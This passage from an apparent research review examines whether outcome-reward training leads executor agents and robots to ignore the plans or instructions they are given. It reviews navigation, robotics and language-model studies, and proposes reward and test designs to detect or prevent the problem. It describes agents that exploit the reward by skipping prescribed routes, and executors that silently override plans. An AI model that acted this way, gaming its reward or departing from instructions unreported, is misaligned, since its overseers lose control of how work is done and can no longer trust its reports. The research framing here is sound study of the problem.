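| 5% | $2.00 | $28.50 | $5.00 | Follow the plan |
| 50% | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 | Ask |
| 95% | $38.00 | $1.50 | $5.00 | Follow the request |

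Strict execution makes sense for a store that almost never attaches the wrong plan. But when a customer explicitly requests an exchange and the plan is for a return, with no reason given for the change, the executor should be much less sure that the plan is right, and asking does much less harm than issuing an unwanted refund. A mismatch matters less for steps that change nothing, so if the plan calls for an unnecessary look at the order's date, the executor can do it.

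The calculation depends on the executor's estimate of *q* being sound, which is the point in doubt. It also leaves out a problem with following the request silently. If the manager's records show an approved return but the warehouse sends out another pair of shoes, somebody has to work out why, so an executor that overrides a plan should at least report that it did.

A store can settle much of this in advance by giving the executor a rule, for example to stop and ask before changing an order if the plan and the request disagree. The tester can then score against that rule, and the objecting executor passes in 86 of 100 runs. The rule also changes what the test measures, since an executor that stops may be obeying the rule rather than using its own judgment. Testing with and without the rule would show how much of the caution comes from it. Without such a rule, the tester should report the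 four outcomes without a pass mark, because a refund shows that the plan influenced the executor but not that it should have.

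## Does training for end results make executors ignore instructions?

Training for end results can teach an agent to ignore instructions about how to reach them. The most direct evidence is a 2019 comparison of agents that navigated simulated buildings. Robots that learned from demonstrations have a related problem, which several methods reduce. The question is still open for language-model executors, because no published study appears to have measured plan-following before and after training with an outcome reward, and the closest studies disagree.

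### The incentive

Suppose a trainer assigns each of the two matched revenue plans, one using invoices and the other using ledger entries, in half of the training runs. Suppose also that the executor gets the right figure in 97% of runs when it uses the ledger and 94% when it uses the invoices. The table shows how often three executors would earn a reward under two rules.

| Executor | Reward for a correct figure | Reward for a correct figure from the assigned source |
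|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Always uses the ledger | 97% | 48.5% |
| Always uses the invoices | 94% | 47% |

Under the first rule, an outcome reward, the executor that follows its plan does slightly worse than the one that always uses the ledger. The request already makes clear what figure the manager wants, and either source supplies it, so the executor gains nothing by reading the plan.

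Let *x* be the probability that the executor uses the ledger when its plan calls for the invoices, and let *r*_L and *r*_I be the success rates of the two routes. The average reward *J* in those runs, and its slope as *x* changes, are

*J* = *x* *r*_L + (1 − *x*) *r*_I

d*J*/d*x* = *r*_L − *r*_I.

If the two routes are equally reliable, the slope is zero, and on average training neither strengthens nor weakens plan-following. Here the slope is 0.03, so in runs where the plan says to use the invoices, training pushes the executor weakly but steadily toward the ledger. Under the second rule, *J* = (1 − *x*) *r*_I and the slope is −0.94, so training pushes it strongly toward the invoices.

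An outcome reward still favors following a plan that contains information the executor needs, such as which of fifty database tables holds the revenue. The risk of ignored instructions is greatest when a capable executor does a familiar task and the plan calls for a slower or less reliable method, such as when a manager wants the invoices added up as a check on the ledger.

Developers sometimes expect an outcome reward to teach plan-following. In *WebAnchor* (2026), the second stage of training is supposed to teach an executor to follow an optimized plan, but the reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't measure whether the executor followed the plan, so the training favors following it only as far as doing so helps the executor find correct answers.

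*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) describes the same gap from the planner's side. A capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan, so a planner rewarded for the executor's success can score highly with poor plans. The researchers instead ran two executors of different ability with and without each plan, and rewarded the planner for how much the plan improved their results.

### Rewarding the destination or the route

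*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of reward directly. Its agents moved through photo-realistic simulations of building interiors, following instructions such as "Turn left, walk up the stairs. Enter the bathroom."

In the existing data set, Room-to-Room, every described route was the shortest way to the goal, so an agent that aimed only to reach the goal would tend to take the described route too. To distinguish following the instructions from reaching the goal, Jain and colleagues built Room-for-Room, which joins pairs of routes, and their instructions, where one route ends near the start of the other. The joined routes average about 20 meters, while the direct way to the goal averages about 10.

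They also defined a path score called *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS). Let *R* be the described route and *P* the path the agent takes. The first part of the score is path coverage,

PC = (1/|*R*|) Σ exp(−*d*(*r*, *P*) / *d*ₜₕ),

where the sum runs over the points *r* on the described route. Here *d*(*r*, *P*) is the distance from a point to the nearest part of the agent's path, and *d*ₜₕ is how close the agent must get to the goal to succeed. A point counts as 1 if the agent passes through it, and less the farther away the agent stays.

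The second part checks whether the agent's path has a sensible length for the share of the route it covers. The expected length is EPL = PC × length(*R*), and the length score is

LS = EPL / (EPL + |EPL − length(*P*)|).

The path score, CLS, is PC × LS. Suppose an agent's coverage (PC) of a 20-meter route is 0.5, so its expected length is 10 meters. If it walks 10 meters, LS is 1 and the path score is 0.5. If it walks 30 meters, LS is 10/(10 + 20) = 1/3 and the path score falls to 0.17.

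Jain and colleagues trained two versions of one agent. The goal-rewarded version earned a reward for each step that brought it closer to the goal, plus 1 for stopping near it. The route-rewarded version earned its reward only at the end, receiving 1 for stopping near the goal plus its path score. Both versions started by imitating the routes in the data. The results below are from buildings that neither version had seen in training.

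| Reward | Instructions at test time | Success | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Goal | Last five tokens | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Goal | None | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Route | Full | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Route | Last five tokens | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| Route | None | 15.5% | 23.0% |

Compared with rewarding the agent for reaching the goal, rewarding it for following the described route raised the path score by 14.2 points and lowered the success rate by 2.5 points. An agent that moved at random had a path score of 22.3%, so the agent rewarded for reaching the goal followed the described route no better than chance.

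But the goal-rewarded version still made some use of its instructions. Without them, its success rate fell from 28.6% to 19.0%, and from 55.5% to 20.7% in buildings it had trained in. It had learned to use the instructions to find the destination, which earned a reward, and to ignore most of the route details. Cutting the instructions to their last five tokens, which tend to concern where to stop, left its path score unchanged.

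Even without instructions, the route-rewarded version had a higher path score than the goal-rewarded version had with them, so some of its advantage did not come from reading the instructions. The effect of the instructions shows more clearly in how far the score fell when they were removed, which was 11.6 points for the route-rewarded version and 3 points for the goal-rewarded version. Jain and colleagues got similar results when they instead replaced the instructions with arbitrary ones from other routes.

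On the original Room-to-Room data, the choice of reward made little difference. Success was 41.1% for the goal-rewarded version and 40.8% for the other, and the path scores were 47.4% and 50.9%. It became obvious that the goal-rewarded version neglected the route only when the described route was no longer the quickest one. Similarly, an executor trained on plans that always describe the obvious method could appear to follow its instructions until a tester swaps in a different plan.

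The goal-rewarded version also earned or lost reward at every step, so the experiment is not a pure test of an outcome reward. On a winding route, following the instructions often means moving away from the goal for a while, and this reward penalized each step away. A reward given only at the end might have done less damage. The agent was also a small network built for this one task, and the paper gives no margins of error.

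### Robots in familiar scenes

More recent evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several that had learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In most of LIBERO's scenes, the demonstrations show only one task.

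The LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps the familiar scenes but gives the robot a different feasible task in each, with 50 new tasks in total. This resembles a swap to a neighboring task, except that no other request competes with the new instruction. The model π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of the standard tasks but only 13.2% of the new ones. In 60.9% of the runs with new instructions, it carried out the old task instead. Given new instructions, OpenVLA-OFT did the new task in 0.4% of runs and the old one in 78.6%.

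A low success rate alone could mean that the new tasks were too hard, but completing the old task instead is a different kind of failure. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from some of the scenes. With the same new instructions, π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could do many of these tasks, but the presence of the familiar object had been causing it to fail.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that some models respond to a new instruction but reach for the wrong place. They asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the old task. π0.5 and its two close relatives usually went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

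Those three models did respond to the instruction, but mostly by using the object's name to recall a location. The object was always in the same place during training, so recalling that place worked as well as looking for the object. An executor that reacts only to the word "ledger" in its plan would be taking a similar shortcut. The result also seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually did the old task. One possible reason is that many of their new targets had been background objects in training or absent from it, so the model had no location to recall.

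### When the scene gives the task away

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how little some robots depend on their instructions by comparing models trained on images alone with models that also received instructions.

| Tasks | Success with instructions | Success with images alone |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
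| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The exception is LIBERO Goal, where the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks. For example, a robot can't tell from the image whether to put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer.

They explain the pattern with a bound from information theory. Let *v* be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. Then

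*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) = *H*(ℓ | *v*) − *H*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*).

The left side measures how closely the action is tied to the instruction once the scene is known. *H*(ℓ | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If each scene has only one task, that uncertainty is zero, so in the training data the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what is already in the image.

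The models trained on images alone show that instructions were unnecessary for most of these tasks, but they don't show that a model trained with instructions would ignore them. Fang and colleagues came closer to showing this by removing the instructions from models trained with them. Without instructions, π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of standard LIBERO tasks.

*NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation models at forks in a route. In each of its 3,252 situations, the model has reached a fork where both branches are open. The model's history, its current view and the part of the instruction it has already carried out stay fixed, and only the rest of the instruction changes. The study compares the model's next four actions and measures how much more likely the correct actions become under the instruction that calls for them.

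| Model | Success on a standard navigation test | Same actions under both instructions | Average increase in the probability of the required actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 1% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 55% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 131% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 44% |

The model with the highest success rate responded least to the instruction. Because Uni-NaVid chooses its actions with some randomness, part of the change in the other 14% of cases may be due to chance. Four models with similar success rates aren't enough to establish a trade-off between success and instruction-following, but they do show that one can't be used to measure the other. The study examined finished models, so its results can't show which part of their training caused the differences.

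These robots received instructions from a person. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a similar problem in a robot whose executor receives a plan from a planner, specifying where each movement should end. The executor barely used this endpoint but did use its other inputs. Erasing the endpoint changed the executor's actions by only 0.6% of their ordinary random variation and caused no drop in success. Swapping the written instruction changed the actions by 158% of that variation, and swapping the main camera image changed them by 281%.

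### From demonstrations to outcome rewards

The LIBERO and RoboCasa models learned by copying demonstrations, so their failures are only indirect evidence about the effects of outcome rewards. But under either kind of training, an input comes to influence a model's actions only if using it improves the score.

When two demonstrated tasks share a scene, a robot has to read the instruction to copy the right one, as the LIBERO Goal results show. But varying the plans isn't enough when an executor is trained with an outcome reward. Suppose a trainer assigns the invoice and ledger plans at random, so that nothing else in the input reveals which plan the executor has. An executor that always uses the ledger will still earn the reward, so it has no reason to use the information in the plan.

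An agent that learns by trial and error can also discover methods that no one demonstrated. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) describes an agent that operates a cloud-computing website by following written documentation. After reinforcement learning, it could depart from the documentation when the prescribed path was missing from the site. In one task, it changed the settings on individual servers instead and succeeded in two of three attempts. Such departures are useful when the written route is unavailable, but a reward for success alone would also encourage them when the written route works but is harder.

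Language-model executors also have a different starting point, because they usually begin this kind of training with a general ability to follow instructions. Rewarding outcomes should do little to remove that ability where both routes work equally well. Swapping plans had large effects on customer-service tasks, so current models can clearly respond to plans, although those tests didn't measure how outcome training affected them. However, Liu and colleagues found that a programming agent kept to a trained habit when the plan reversed the order of its work.

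### Making the instruction necessary

One remedy is to add training examples in which the same scene calls for different actions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this without collecting new demonstrations. At points in existing recordings where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposed another instruction and a simple command that would start to carry it out. If the robot had turned right toward a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to a door on the left. A separate model that could follow simple commands then generated a few steps of the new movement.

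In real-world navigation tests, training with the added examples roughly doubled a robot's success rate, raising it by about 27 percentage points, even though human judges found only about 70% of the added labels correct. The added examples also doubled a robot arm's success rate when the scene included other objects that could have suggested a different task. Without those objects, the arm did about equally well with or without the added examples, as one would expect if instructions matter only when the scene leaves the task in doubt.

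Even a few demonstrations of alternative tasks can help. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no alternative demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two.

They also tried a remedy that works after training. The robot calculates its next movement twice, once with the instruction (*a*₁) and once without it (*a*₀), and makes the movement

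*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary movement *a*₁. For π0.5 they set ω to 1.5, which makes the effect of the instruction 1.5 times as large. If the arm would ordinarily move 2 cm left without the instruction and 1 cm left with it, it moves 0.5 cm left when ω is 1.5. They got the movement without an instruction either by leaving the instruction out of π0.5's input or by training a second model on images alone.

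| Method | New task completed | Old task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Amplified, with the instruction left out of π0.5's input | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Amplified, with a separate image-only model | 21.7% | 36.2% |

The last method cut completions of the old task by 24.7 points but raised completions of the new one by only 8.5. In many runs, the robot no longer did the old task but still failed at the new one. The method also can't help when an instruction has no effect on the movement, because *a*₁ − *a*₀ is then zero and there is nothing to amplify.

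Another result from the same study fits the incentive argument well, because training that sometimes withholds the instruction teaches a model to act without it. Fang and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, a common technique in image generation. On one group of new tasks, its success rate fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and it completed the old task in 86.5% of runs.

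Lian and colleagues instead changed the model's training objective to favor actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. Average success on a set of unfamiliar simulated scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Language models before and after training

The closest studies that compare language models before and after training concern instructions about the form of an answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added rules, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese, to 420 math problems from existing collections. They trained four small models by rewarding correct answers to math problems, and measured how often each model followed all the rules in a problem.

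| Model | All rules followed, before | All rules followed, after | Math accuracy, before | Math accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 32.6% |

All four models followed the rules less often after training, but three of the drops were small (two, four and eight problems). Only Qwen2.5-7B changed much, dropping by 23 problems. None of the models followed the rules often before training, so their rates had little room to fall.

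The outcome reward may not be the main cause either. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate another model's written solutions lowered its score further, to 7.9%. Response length also seems to matter. When Fu and colleagues trained another model with an outcome reward and a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer, rule-following rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but with a limit of 8,000 it fell to 14.3%. Repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its math accuracy fell from 70% to 63.8%. Long reasoning puts more text between a rule and the answer, and a long task can similarly put a lot of text between the plan and the executor's current step.

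Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, got a different result. They trained two models with a reward for correct math answers and tested them on general instruction-following prompts, with 32 attempts at each. Average compliance rose by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points. The models had become more consistent, with more prompts that they followed on every attempt and more that they never followed.

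A tester who looked only at the average swap effect could miss this kind of change, because the average might rise after training even as a growing minority of plans have no effect on the executor in any run. Such cases are also hard to repair with further reinforcement learning, because common methods compare several attempts at one task and reinforce the better ones. If the executor never uses the invoices, the trainer has no attempt that uses them to reinforce.

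The two studies used different models and prompts, and Wei and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so the disagreement may be due to these differences or to chance. In any case, a rule against commas differs from a plan because it affects the form of the answer rather than how the work is done.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with outcome rewards and examined whether their written reasoning affected their answers. The outcome reward alone didn't ensure that it did, possibly because the models could solve some of the tasks without reasoning. Adding a reward aimed at the reasoning itself increased its effect on the answers without reducing accuracy. The models wrote this reasoning themselves, though, and might treat a plan from someone else differently.

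### Rewarding the assigned plan

A trainer can give the executor a reason to read the plan by choosing one of two valid plans at random and rewarding the executor only if it gets the right result by the assigned route. The second rule in the revenue example works this way. Both sources still give the right figure, but the executor has to read the plan to know which one will earn the reward. An executor that always uses the ledger loses about half its rewards.

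No published work appears to have trained a language-model executor on swapped plans like this. Several projects reward plan-following in other ways:

- *PilotRL* (2025) comes closest. Its executor earns a reward partly for output that matches the current step of a supplied plan. A stronger model writes several candidate plans and selects the most suitable one. Assigning the other workable candidates at random would turn this into training on swapped plans.
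- In *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), the planner stays fixed while a second component learns to carry out its plans. The reward combines the quality of the final report with how well each part of the work covers the points the plan assigned to it.
- Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model with half of its reward based on following a prescribed procedure. On types of procedure it had not trained on, accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5. In their tasks, however, the procedure also produces the right answer, so the executor had a reason to follow it even without the extra reward.
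- In *Plan Before Search* (2026), a search agent earns a reward for keeping to its own plan only when its answer is wrong. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the agent kept to the plan, so the incentive to ignore the plan remains.

Training on swapped plans would require many pairs of plans that both work. The trainer would also have to check where the final figure came from, because the executor could otherwise search the invoices as instructed but copy the total from the ledger. The trainer should leave some kinds of swap out of training and use them to test whether the executor has learned to follow plans in general or only to respond to words like "invoices" and "ledger."

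The executor could also learn to follow plans too literally. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* reports that one version of its robot relied too much on the planned endpoint. That version responded to changes in the camera image only 27% as much as the version that ignored the plan, and it succeeded in only 15% of tasks because it didn't use the image to correct its movements. A trainer could guard against this by including some faulty or mismatched plans and rewarding the executor for stopping to ask about them.

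Researchers could test whether outcome training weakens plan-following by training three copies of one model differently. The first would receive randomly assigned valid plans and earn a reward for any correct result. The second would get the same tasks and plans but earn a reward only for correct results reached by following the assigned plan. The third would train for as long on unrelated work, to show the effect of further training alone. Researchers would run the same plan swap tests on all three before, during and after training, using tasks left out of the training set. They would repeat the procedure several times because training runs vary.

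They would also need runs without a plan, because a new habit can look like a loss of plan-following. If the first copy starts using the ledger when it has no plan, but still uses the invoices when a plan tells it to, it has learned a preference that a plan can override.

| Change in the copy trained with an outcome reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Default behavior changes, swap effect stays the same | It has a new habit but still follows plans |
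| Swap effect falls, but not in the other two copies | The outcome reward weakened plan-following |
| Swap effect falls by a similar amount in the copy trained on unrelated work | Further training of any kind weakened it |
| Swap effect falls only when one plan takes much more effort | It follows plans when they are convenient |
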